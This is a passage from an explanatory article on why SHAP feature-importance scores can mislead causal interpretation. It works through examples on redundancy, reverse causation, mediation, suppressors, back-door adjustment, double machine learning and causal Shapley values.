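Any coefficients a for X and b for V that add up to 2 will predict the wear perfectly. Ridge regression, a common form of linear regression, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, so it favors the pair with the smallest sum. That sum is 2² + 0² = 4 if X has the whole coefficient, but only 1² + 1² = 2 if the two features split it evenly. Ridge therefore gives each feature a coefficient of 1 (slightly less, because the penalty also shrinks the total), and the odometer gets half the credit. With nine copies in the dataset instead of one, the distance would get only a tenth of the credit.

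Lasso tends to keep only one of several correlated features. If it keeps the odometer, the only cause of tyre wear scores zero.

Conditional SHAP divides the credit evenly between identical features, whatever their coefficients are. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over many models to fix unstable rankings, but here that also produces a tie, which is stable but ranks a cause equal to a non-cause. Swapping the two columns would leave the dataset unchanged, so no calculation on these data can identify which of them wears out the tyres.

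### Reverse causation

Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and 80% of them take a certain drug, compared with 1% of everyone else. A model whose only input is whether someone takes the drug will predict a 90% chance of disease for those who do and 2% for those who don't. Its average prediction is 10%, so taking the drug has a SHAP value of about +0.80, even though the drug doesn't cause the disease and giving it up wouldn't cure anyone.

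Effects of the outcome can also take credit away from its real causes. Let Y be the amount of scarring in a worker's lungs, A the worker's past exposure to asbestos, and B breathlessness:

Y = A + noise (variance 1)

B = Y + noise (variance 0.25)

If exposure (A) has a variance of 1, the best prediction of scarring from exposure and breathlessness (B) is 0.2A + 0.8B. Breathlessness has the larger coefficient and also varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 against 1, so its importance score is six times as high. But one more unit of exposure adds one unit of scarring, while relieving the breathlessness would not reduce scarring at all.

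Adding breathlessness to the model cuts the mean squared error from 1, with exposure alone, to 0.2. A doctor making a diagnosis wants that accuracy, but someone looking for a way to prevent scarring would be misled. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn against using attributions to choose interventions, and note that people have used attributions from models of intensive-care mortality to identify possible ones, such as medications. Treating a symptom may leave the condition unchanged, even though changing the symptom's value would change the model's output.

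This is probably the easiest of the five mechanisms to guard against. Cheng and colleagues point out that experts in a field usually know which variables come after the outcome, even when they can't say how the other variables affect each other.

### Mediation

In the lung cancer example, the price of cigarettes affects the disease only through smoking. Write X for the price, M for smoking and Y for the risk of cancer, and suppose that

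M = −2X + noise

Y = 3M + noise

Raising the price of cigarettes by one unit lowers smoking by 2 and therefore the risk by 6. But once a model includes the amount smoked, M, the price adds no information. The best model is 3M, so the marginal SHAP value of the price is zero for everyone. A government that used this ranking to choose between policies would dismiss a cigarette tax.

Conditional SHAP gives the price −3x, half of its effect. Learning the price before smoking changes the expected risk by −6x, learning it after smoking changes nothing, and SHAP averages the two. If the analyst removes smoking from the model, the price gets the full −6x in both versions of SHAP. The price and the disease are the same in every case, so the attributions differ only because of which other columns the model includes and which value function the analyst chose.

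An indirect cause should score zero if its mediators are in the model, even when confounding and reverse causation are ruled out. Cheng and colleagues consider a test that switches a yes/no feature on and off in a model, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the change in the prediction. They prove that under four conditions this average is nonzero for every direct cause of the outcome and zero for every other feature. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, the data must be faithful to the causal graph, no variable may be missing, and no input may be an effect of the outcome.

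Leaving out a mediator causes a different problem when explaining one person's outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. Suppose that half of the applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are independent. The average chance of a loan is then 25%. Knowing either that Alice is a woman or that her credit is bad lowers it to zero, so both features get a SHAP value of −0.125, even though her credit played no part in the bank's decision.

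Asking what would have happened otherwise doesn't identify the cause either. If Alice had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been better, she would still have been rejected as a woman. Urbaniak and colleagues resolve the case by holding fixed the fact that, in the actual decision process, Alice did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender was the cause. If the bank had looked at credit first and gender second, it would have made the same decisions and SHAP would have given the same values, but Alice would have been rejected for her credit.

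### Suppression: the breakfast example

In the lung cancer example, allergy doesn't predict cancer on its own but becomes useful once we know that someone coughs. Features like this are called suppressors, because a model can use them to remove noise from another feature. Martin and Haufe use an example about diabetes to show how suppressors mislead.

A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

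G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and 15% of patients have it. U is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate and diabetes are independent, and both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider.

Suppose the reading is 129. What it means depends on the breakfast:

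| Carbohydrate C | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes if G = 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 133 | 99% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 15% |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 0.03% |

After a small breakfast, 129 is far too high for a healthy patient. After a medium one it lies exactly halfway between the two expected readings, so the probability stays at 15%. After a large one, breakfast explains nearly all of the rise. The general formula follows from Bayes' rule:

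P(Y = 1 | G, C) = 1 / (1 + exp[−0.4(G − 0.4C − 109.3)])

Martin and Haufe round the last number to 109. The minus sign in front of 0.4C means that, among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes. The model is correct about this, and a doctor who knew what a patient had eaten should reason the same way.

The model predicts a 99% probability of diabetes for the patient who ate 20. To compute conditional Shapley values, we compare this with the predictions from less information. Knowing only the breakfast leaves the probability at 15%. Knowing only the reading does too, because 129 is halfway between the average readings of healthy and diabetic patients. The probability rises by 84 percentage points only when both are known, so each feature gets +0.42. For the patient who ate 100, each gets about −0.07. In a SHAP plot, small breakfasts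 therefore appear on the higher-risk side and large ones on the lower-risk side, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

If the patient really had eaten more, the model's prediction would not have changed, because an extra 40 units of carbohydrate raise the glucose reading by 16 and G − 0.4C stays the same. The prediction changes only if someone edits the breakfast column without changing the glucose column. Haufe and colleagues describe a simpler model whose output is also independent of one of its inputs, and they question what it means to say that a model "uses" such a feature.

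In their more ordinary example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model will compare each patient's blood pressure with what is usual at that age, and age will get a nonzero score. Similarly, a high score for a protected attribute such as gender isn't proof of discrimination, because the model may be using gender to correct another measurement for differences between men and women.

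Martin and Haufe use "suppressor" more broadly than most, for any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. This includes features that do affect the outcome, and their scores can have the wrong sign. In a second simulated example, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. The model also uses two blood-sugar measurements, which both diabetes and BMI push up. A high BMI raises the predicted risk when considered alone but lowers it at a given blood-sugar level, because BMI explains part of the blood sugar. The Shapley formula gives two-thirds of the weight to comparisons at a given blood-sugar level, and the overall values for high BMI are negative.

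They found a similar reversal in a causal model fitted to measurements of eight proteins. High levels of a protein called PKC go with slightly higher levels of the target protein, but PKC's Shapley values are mixed or negative.

### Earlier work on suppressors

The term is much older than SHAP. Martin and Haufe trace it to Horst and colleagues (1941) and Conger (1974), and note that the older definitions partly contradict each other. The current debate about explaining machine-learning models goes back to brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues worried that researchers read a large coefficient as a sign that a brain region is involved in a task. In the extreme case, a surgeon might rely on such coefficients to decide where to cut.

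In their first example, one channel measures the brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel measures only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best model has coefficients of 1 and −1. If s = 1 and d = 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and their marginal SHAP values are +4 and −3. The second channel gets a large attribution although it contains no brain signal.

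In the second example, the channel without the signal has a coefficient twice as large as the informative channel's. Its correlation with the outcome is about 0.04, against 0.83 for the informative channel, but combining the two raises the correlation to 0.92. SHAP importance also takes into account how much each feature varies, which helps somewhat here because the uninformative channel varies much less. With the means and variances in the example, its importance score is about 40% of the informative channel's.

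Ten years later, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived exact formulas for SHAP and other methods in a two-feature problem of this type. The marginal SHAP value of the suppressor is its coefficient times its value. Conditional SHAP halves that term and adds another that depends on the informative feature, so neither version gives the suppressor zero. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign it importance.

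Some methods give the suppressor a score of zero, including one that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. Using those correlations can't be enough, since conditional SHAP also uses them and gives the suppressor a nonzero score. Wilming and colleagues also found a score of zero with a kind of Shapley value that divides the share of variance explained among the features, but Martin and Haufe object that this result holds only for the example and approximation used there.

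The problem also occurs with images. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes images in which a model must tell a T-shape from an L-shape. In some of them, smoothed noise makes background pixels correlate with pixels inside the shape. Explanation methods tend to highlight those background pixels, and their scores on the benchmark drop.

How serious this problem is depends on what "important" should mean. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard, any nonzero score for a suppressor is a false positive. But a suppressor can belong to the Markov boundary, in which case removing it would make the model less accurate. A nonzero score for breakfast is therefore reasonable as a measure of what the model relies on,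 but it doesn't show that breakfast predicts diabetes on its own or causes it.

### Scoring features one at a time

One way to avoid suppression is to ignore the other features. The score of a feature Xⱼ is then

E[Y | Xⱼ] − E[Y]

which is how far the expected outcome moves when we learn Xⱼ and nothing else. If a feature is independent of the outcome, this is always zero. Breakfast gets zero, as it should. According to Martin and Haufe, several recent remedies for suppression amount to fitting each feature to the outcome separately, including the one in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

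Cheng and colleagues filter out features that are independent of the outcome. Suppose a dataset lacks air pressure itself but includes the reading of a mercury barometer, which also rises a little when the room is warm. A good storm model will use the room temperature to correct the reading, so the temperature gets a score although it has nothing to do with storms. This is suppression, even though none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome. A test would show that room temperature and storms are independent, so the analyst could remove temperature from the list of possible causes.

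Scores that measure one feature at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. For example, suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up (Y = X₁ XOR X₂). If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the light has a 50% chance of being on, whether or not we know the position of one switch. Both switches therefore score zero, even though flipping either one always changes the light. Shapley values do better because they also count what a feature adds when the other is known. Each switch gets +0.25 when the light is on and −0.25 when it is off.

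Martin and Haufe's example of this point, the product Y = X₁ × X₂ of two features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, doesn't work. The average of Y is 0.25 but rises to 0.5 when X₁ = 1, so X₁ has a nonzero score on its own. The product would behave like the light switches if the values were −1 and 1.

Scoring features one at a time also works badly for some of the other mechanisms. The table compares each feature's real effect with its coefficient in two models, one with all the recorded features and one with only that feature. For the drug, the recorded features now include severity.

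| Feature | Effect of raising it by one unit | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Odometer reading | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Breathlessness | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Asbestos exposure | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cigarette price | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Heartbeat channel | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Neither column of coefficients matches the effects in every example. Including the other feature is right for the drug, because severity is a confounder that the model has to hold fixed, but wrong for asbestos, cigarettes and the heartbeat, where the other feature is an effect of the outcome, a mediator or a collider. When three variables are all correlated with each other, you usually can't tell from the correlations which of these situations applies, so Martin and Haufe's correction, cc-Shapley, requires a causal graph.

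## When does an importance score match a causal effect?

In the drug example, adding severity to the dataset was enough to change the coefficient for the dose from −0.5 to its true effect of +1. More generally, a feature's SHAP values reflect its total effect on the outcome when four conditions hold:

- The model is accurate, so its prediction is close to the true average outcome for every combination of inputs.
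- No hidden variable confounds the feature and the outcome.
- The other inputs don't nearly duplicate the feature, so the fitting procedure can't shift credit between them.
- The inputs include no mediators between the feature and the outcome, and no effects of the outcome.

An analyst can assess the first condition by testing the model on new data, and the third by checking how strongly the inputs are correlated. The other two depend on how the world works, and judging them requires at least part of a causal graph.

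### Partial dependence plots and the back-door criterion

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 40, leaves the other columns alone, averages the predictions, then repeats this for other ages. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, note that the formula for this plot, which Friedman proposed in 2001, is the same as one Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observational data.

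Partial dependence: PD(x) = E[ f(x, X_C) ]

Back-door adjustment: E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = E[ E[ Y | X = x, X_C ] ]

Here X is the feature, X_C stands for the other inputs, and the outer average runs over the overall distribution of X_C. The two formulas give the same number if the model f has learned the true average outcome for each combination of inputs.

Pearl's formula gives the causal effect if X_C meets the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

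1. No variable in X_C is a descendant of the feature, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from the feature to it.
2. X_C blocks every back-door path, which is a path between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature.

Holding a confounder or mediator fixed blocks the path through it, but holding a collider or one of its descendants fixed can open a path that the collider otherwise blocks.

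Suppose the barometer is wrong on one day in ten, whatever the weather, and the dataset also records the true air pressure. Storms then follow 48.7% of low readings and 7.5% of high ones. The only back-door path runs from the barometer through air pressure to the storm, and adjusting for air pressure blocks it. Once we know the pressure, the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm, so the formula gives 21.5% for both low and high readings, the same as when a coin toss set the needle. An accurate model with both inputs would have a flat partial dependence plot for the barometer.

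The third condition is necessary because the formula uses the storm rate on days with a low reading and high pressure. If the barometer were never wrong, no such days would exist. The model would still make a prediction for them, but that prediction would depend on how the fitting procedure split the credit between the reading and the pressure.

A marginal SHAP value averages comparisons between the model's prediction at the feature's actual value and its predictions at other values from the data, with the other inputs held fixed in each comparison. If the model is accurate and the back-door criterion holds, each comparison gives the feature's causal effect among cases with those inputs, so the SHAP value is an average of causal effects.

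An importance score also depends on how much the feature varies. Suppose raising the price of cigarettes by one unit lowers the risk of cancer by 6, but prices are on average only 0.1 units from their mean. In a model that leaves out smoking, price gets an importance score of 0.6. A feature with an effect of 1 per unit, whose values are on average 2 units from their mean, gets a score of 2. So even under ideal conditions, the ranking doesn't show which intervention could achieve the most.

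The back-door criterion applies to one feature at a time. In a model that includes both smoking and the price of cigarettes, smoking may meet the criterion, but the price can't, because it affects smoking. Every feature in a model can meet the criterion only if no input influences another, which is rare in data about people. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show "natural direct effects", which are how the model's output changes when one feature changes and the others keep the values they already had. These equal total effects only if none of the feature's effect passes through the other inputs.

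Zhao and Hastie illustrate both situations with data on the fuel economy of 398 car models. They assume that a car's acceleration depends on its weight, engine and other recorded features but influences none of them, so its partial dependence plot can show a total effect. Acceleration correlates strongly with miles per gallon, but the plots from three types of model suggest a small effect whose direction varies by model. A car's region of origin influences all the other features. Its total effect is therefore the difference in average miles per gallon between regions, and Japanese cars have the highest average. A model that also includes engine size and weight shows a much smaller difference, which is only the direct effect.

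In another of Zhao and Hastie's examples, on 506 areas of Boston, the plots suggest that air pollution hardly affects house prices until it passes a certain level, where prices drop. They leave open whether pollution or remaining confounding explains the drop.

Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't settle that, because observational data alone can neither confirm nor refute the back-door criterion, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explains. If we know only doses and recoveries, a slope of −0.5 is equally consistent with a harmful drug without confounding and with a helpful drug that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients.

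Cheng and colleagues try to avoid needing a full graph. A second version of their theorem, about switching a feature on and off in the model, allows hidden causes of the outcome if each has a recorded cause or effect. They accept these recorded stand-ins as correct answers, so the barometer would count as correct because it is a recorded effect of the hidden air pressure. That may be enough for their aim of judging whether a model is plausible, but it doesn't help someone decide what to change.

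### Why randomized features are different

If a coin toss decides which customers get a discount, nothing else influences the discount. No arrow points into it on the causal graph, so there are no back-door paths to block. Hidden variables may still affect the outcome, but they can't confound the discount's effect on it. Without randomization, the analyst has to find variables that block any back-door paths. Measuring and adjusting for all of the feature's direct causes is enough, according to *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*.

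Randomization also prevents most redundancy, because a coin toss is independent of everything that came before it. In a small sample, the toss may still correlate with other features by chance.

Mediators remain a problem, because they can take credit from a randomized feature if they are among the inputs.

### The customer-renewal simulation

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, tests SHAP against known causal effects. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg, simulate 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they can calculate each feature's true effect by changing that feature and running the simulation again.

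The dataset has eight features: the customer's discount, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, reported bugs, sales calls, interactions with the company, and the state of the regional economy. It is missing two variables that influence renewal: how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they have run into.

Dillon and colleagues trained a model with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, and calculated its SHAP values. Discount, ad spend and reported bugs had the highest importance scores. The table compares the SHAP values of five features with their true effects.

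| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | positive | positive, close to the truth | none |
| Ad spend | zero | positive | redundancy with usage and last upgrade |
| Sales calls | positive | positive but too small | interactions are a mediator |
| Discount | slightly positive | negative | product need is hidden |
| Reported bugs | zero | positive | product need and bugs encountered are hidden |

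The program draws the state of the economy independently of everything else, so the economy behaves like a randomized feature. In a real dataset, an analyst could check that this feature shares little information with the other inputs, but would need to know the business to rule out a hidden confounder.

The hidden variable, product need, affects renewal much more than discounts do. According to the program's equations, the largest possible discount would raise a customer's chance of renewing from 50% to about 54%. A one-unit increase in product need, about one standard deviation, would directly raise it from 50% to 78%. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, so a large discount is mainly a sign that the customer doesn't need the product.

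Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew because they tend to rely on the product. They use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they are more likely to report them. But encountering a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, and reporting it has no effect. Dillon and colleagues imagine someone reading the association as causal and telling the chief of engineering to introduce bugs to keep customers.

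The result for ad spend is more dangerous because it looks sensible. In the simulation, the company spends on each customer roughly in proportion to usage and adds a large extra amount after a recent upgrade. Usage and upgrades both affect renewal, so ad spend summarizes two of its causes. Because XGBoost penalizes complicated models, it may use ad spend in place of those two causes. A company that trusted the SHAP plot might increase its advertising budget before discovering the mistake.

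Sales calls show that randomizing a feature isn't enough to make its SHAP values match its causal effect. The program assigns the calls at random, but they lead to interactions, which also affect renewal. For about four in five customers, the number of interactions equals the number of sales calls, so XGBoost can easily attribute the calls' effect to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model with sales calls as its only input, the SHAP values matched the true effect more closely. Retraining this way also removed usage, discounts and reported bugs, which the calls influence by increasing the customer's need for the product.

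### Double machine learning

To correct the result for ad spend, Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one feature while adjusting for others. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders, and subtract its prediction from each customer's actual ad spend.
2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its prediction from the actual outcome.
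3. Fit a regression of what is left of renewal on what is left of ad spend. The slope is the estimated effect.

The drug example shows why this works. The dose is X = U + e and recovery is Y = X − 3U, where U is severity and e is the part of the dose that severity doesn't explain. If severity is in the dataset, the best prediction of the dose is U, which leaves e. The best prediction of recovery is U − 3U = −2U, which leaves (X − 3U) + 2U = X − U = e. The two remainders are equal, so regressing one on the other gives a slope of 1, the drug's true effect. The method uses only e, which is as good as random.

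An ordinary model has to divide the association with the outcome between dose and severity, and a penalty on its coefficients can distort that division. Double machine learning first subtracts the parts of the treatment and outcome that the confounders predict, then estimates the slope from what remains. Errors in the two prediction models affect the slope mainly through their product, so moderate errors change it little. The treatment still has to vary in ways the confounders don't predict. If usage and upgrades determined ad spend exactly, the first step would leave no variation in ad spend from which to estimate its effect.

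With the other seven features as controls, the method found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (p = 0.85). If the true effect were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 85% of the time. The true effect is known to be zero here, but in a real study this result wouldn't prove that.

The same method fails for discounts because it can't adjust for product need. It estimates a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Discounts have little redundancy with the recorded features, so an analyst who checked only the correlations among inputs would miss the problem.

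The estimated effect also depends on which variables the analyst controls for. If an analyst controls for interactions, double machine learning measures only the part of the sales calls' effect that doesn't pass through them. Dillon and colleagues suggest controlling for a variable when in doubt, because unnecessary controls tend to hide or split real effects, while missing controls tend to create false ones. This advice is reasonable if the variable is either a confounder or a mediator, but poor if it might be a collider, as in the breakfast example, where holding blood glucose fixed made carbohydrate look protective.

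When a confounder is hidden, Dillon and colleagues recommend measuring it, or something correlated with it, if possible. Otherwise the analyst needs some source of randomization. A randomized experiment is the best option, and they list three methods for situations where a full experiment is impossible:

- **Instrumental variables:** the company can't assign customers to use a new feature, but it can send a random selection of them an email that encourages it. If the email affects renewal only through use of the feature, the difference in renewals reveals the feature's effect.
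- **Difference-in-differences:** the company introduces a change for some groups earlier than for others, and the analyst compares how their renewal rates develop. This assumes that the rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.
- **Regression discontinuity:** only customers with revenue above $5,000 a month qualify for a treatment, so the analyst compares those just above the limit with those just below it.

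### How published research reads the scores

Researchers often skip these steps. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME (which approximates a model near one case with a simple linear model). Of these papers, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world and not only about the model. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

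Wang and colleagues cite one paper that uses SHAP to find out which smartphone features customers prefer, and another that uses it to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. A third proposes machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression. Typical claims in the literature are that a positive SHAP value shows a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, or that a feature ranking gives policymakers evidence for how to improve it. The 42.5% also includes papers that infer only an association, so it isn't a count of explicitly causal claims.

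Wang and colleagues then tested how well SHAP and LIME recover known relationships. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the numbers of nonlinear terms and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several types of model and explained the most accurate one. They measured two things:

- **Direction:** when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, does its SHAP value move in the same direction as the true outcome?
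- **Strength:** does the ranking by importance score match the ranking from applying SHAP to the true function that generated the data?

On average, SHAP did well on both measures and better than LIME. But results varied widely. In the worst cases, the rank correlation for strength fell to about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Correlation between features hurt the results most. A gain of five percentage points in accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in the direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. But accuracy didn't guarantee a reliable ranking. In one dataset, ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of each other ranked the same feature anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20.

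These tests are easier than most real causal questions. The true function uses only recorded features, so there are no hidden confounders, and the outcome doesn't influence any input. The tests also measure only direct effects, because they change one feature while holding the others fixed. The failures therefore come from limited data and from the fact that different models can fit the same data equally well.

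Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the rankings of several equally accurate models to flag unreliable attributions. Across the datasets, agreement between the models correlated at 0.79 with the accuracy of the importance ranking, but at only 0.33 with the accuracy of the directions. The check can't detect hidden confounding. In the renewal data, large discounts predict fewer renewals, so ten accurate models could all give the wrong sign for the effect.

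In medicine, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) simulated the childhoods of 100,000 people using probabilities from a real cohort (*Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*). They used twelve rules to decide who became ill, based on the timing, frequency and order of adverse events. They then trained six types of model and compared the SHAP values with the rules.

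For a simple rule in which earlier losses carried more weight, the SHAP plots for the whole population were enough to guess the mechanism. Another rule made people ill if a "dynamic" event came before their first loss and they had no socioeconomic adversity. One neural network scored 99.98% at predicting this outcome, on a measure where 100% is perfect. Yet for one person who became ill, SHAP gave that network's dynamic events negative values, as if they had protected the person. Coupland and colleagues inspected plots for selected individuals and did not calculate an overall error rate, so the example shows that such reversals happen but not how often. SHAP also gives each event a single number, which can't express a rule about the order of events.

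Other medical papers show that these rankings are common but don't count how many authors misread them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that used explanation methods. SHAP was the most common method, and most studies used the methods to rank features over the whole dataset. Few connected the results to treatment decisions.

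Some papers caution readers about how to interpret importance scores. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, warns that its highest-ranked features may only be markers of how ill the patients are. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* notes that a model may rely on blood pressure and blood flow in the uterine artery to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication, but that this doesn't prove changing either would prevent the disease. *How Interpretable Machine Learning Can Benefit Process Understanding in the Geosciences* (2024) also warns of common mistakes that lead to misleading conclusions.

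A description of a SHAP value can be wrong even when it is only about the model. Sarpong and Commey found published papers stating that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's SHAP value. In the earlier demand model, one more degree adds 2 to the prediction on any day, whatever temperature's SHAP value is.

### What to check before calling a feature a cause

An important feature can be a good starting point for a causal study. The steps below start with the easiest checks, so an analyst can drop many candidates before running an experiment.

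1. **Define the change.** Decide what someone would actually do to the feature, by how much, and whether the total or the direct effect matters. "Raise the discount from 10% to 20% at renewal" is a question that a study can answer. "Is the discount important?" is not.
2. **Check the timing.** Remove effects of the outcome from the inputs. For a total effect, also remove anything that the feature influences. Then retrain the model, because the old SHAP values describe the old set of inputs.
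3. **Check the model.** Test its accuracy on new data, then train equally accurate models with different seeds and methods. If the feature's rank or direction changes from one to the next, the data don't support a conclusion about it. Look for other inputs that nearly duplicate it.
4. **Draw the graph.** Ask people who know the field what determines the feature, including things that nobody recorded. For discounts, the sales staff could have explained that they offer more to customers who seem likely to leave. List the back-door paths and see whether the recorded variables block them.
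5. **Estimate the effect.** If they do, use a method designed for this purpose, such as double machine learning, and report its margin of error. Try more than one method, since *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* reports that estimates sometimes disagree even about the sign. If an important confounder is hidden, go straight to the next step.
6. **Run an experiment.** Assign the change at random and compare the outcomes. If that is impossible, look for partial randomization, such as a staged introduction or a sharp cut-off.

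Wang and colleagues cite studies that follow parts of this sequence. Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated those features' effects with causal forests, a machine-learning method for treatment effects. Senoner and colleagues used SHAP to form hypotheses about quality problems in semiconductor manufacturing and tested them in practice.

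An experiment is valuable even when the causal graph is correct, because real interventions rarely change only one thing. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* calculates Shapley values from a causal model but cautions that they may not predict the result of treatment. Surgery on a twisted thigh bone can change several aspects of a patient's walk at once, and the patient may compensate for the correction. A trial of the operation measures the combined effect of these changes.

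## What do Shapley values gain when a causal graph is added?

An analyst with a causal graph can use it to choose a model's inputs, then retrain the model and calculate SHAP values as usual. Several researchers have instead built the graph into the Shapley calculation, so the model can keep all its inputs. Some proposals favour certain orders of the features, some change how the known features enter v(S), and some replace the model's prediction with the real outcome.

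In the earlier example with two correlated features, the model outputs x₂ and ignores x₁, the correlation is 0.8, and we explain the output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5. The marginal values are 0 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, while the conditional values are 0.4 and 1.1. Neither calculation takes into account whether x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₁, or something else influences both.

### Putting causes first

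An ordinary Shapley value gives every order of the features the same weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow unequal weights. Their "distal" version counts only orders that put known causes before their effects, while a "proximate" version puts effects first.

If x₁ influences x₂, the distal version allows only the order x₁, then x₂. Learning x₁ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and then learning x₂ raises it to 1.5. The asymmetric Shapley values are therefore 0.8 for x₁ and 0.7 for x₂, so x₁ gets more credit than x₂, even though x₂ is the only feature the model uses.

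Unequal weights violate symmetry, the property that two features get the same value if they add the same amount to every set of other features. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable when one feature determines another. In the tyre example, conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly between the distance driven and the odometer reading. If distance comes first, it gets all the credit, because the odometer reading then adds no information.

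The method works with partial knowledge of the graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which include education, marital status and occupation. Only one in 495 possible orders meets this condition. Sex had a fairly small conditional importance but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so when all features are treated equally, much of the credit goes to them.

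A variant of the proximate order tests for discrimination. Suppose an employer may consider applicants' qualifications but not their sex. If qualifications come first in the order, sex gets credit only for what it adds once the qualifications are known.

### Setting the known features by intervention

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead. Their causal Shapley values use

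v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

To calculate this, we intervene to set the features in S, let the other features respond according to the causal graph, and average the model's predictions. If x₁ influences x₂, setting x₁ to 1 raises the average of x₂ to 0.8, so v is 0.8 when S contains only x₁. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (0.4, 1.1). If x₂ influences x₁, or a hidden variable influences both, setting x₁ doesn't change x₂, so v stays at 0 and the Shapley values are (0, 1.5).

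| Relation between the features | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ influences x₂ | (0.4, 1.1) | (0.8, 0.7) |
| x₂ influences x₁ | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| A hidden variable influences both | (0, 1.5) | (0.4, 1.1) |
| Each influences the other | (0.4, 1.1) | (0.4, 1.1) |

Every row uses the same model and data and differs only in the assumed graph, yet the Shapley value of x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.8.

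In the first row, the causal values match the conditional ones only because the model ignores x₁. If the model's output were x₁ + x₂, the conditional values would be (0.8, 1.7) and the causal values (1.4, 1.1). The two differ because conditional averaging also credits x₂ for predicting x₁, which x₂ does not influence.

The third row shows a flaw in asymmetric values. Frye and colleagues restrict the feature orderings but still use ordinary conditioning, so when a hidden variable links the features, x₁ gets credit for a change in x₂ that x₁ could not cause.

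Asymmetric Shapley values can also change when the data don't. When the hallway light is on, each of its two switches gets +0.25. Heskes and colleagues show that if an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first switch to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, while the causal values stay the same.

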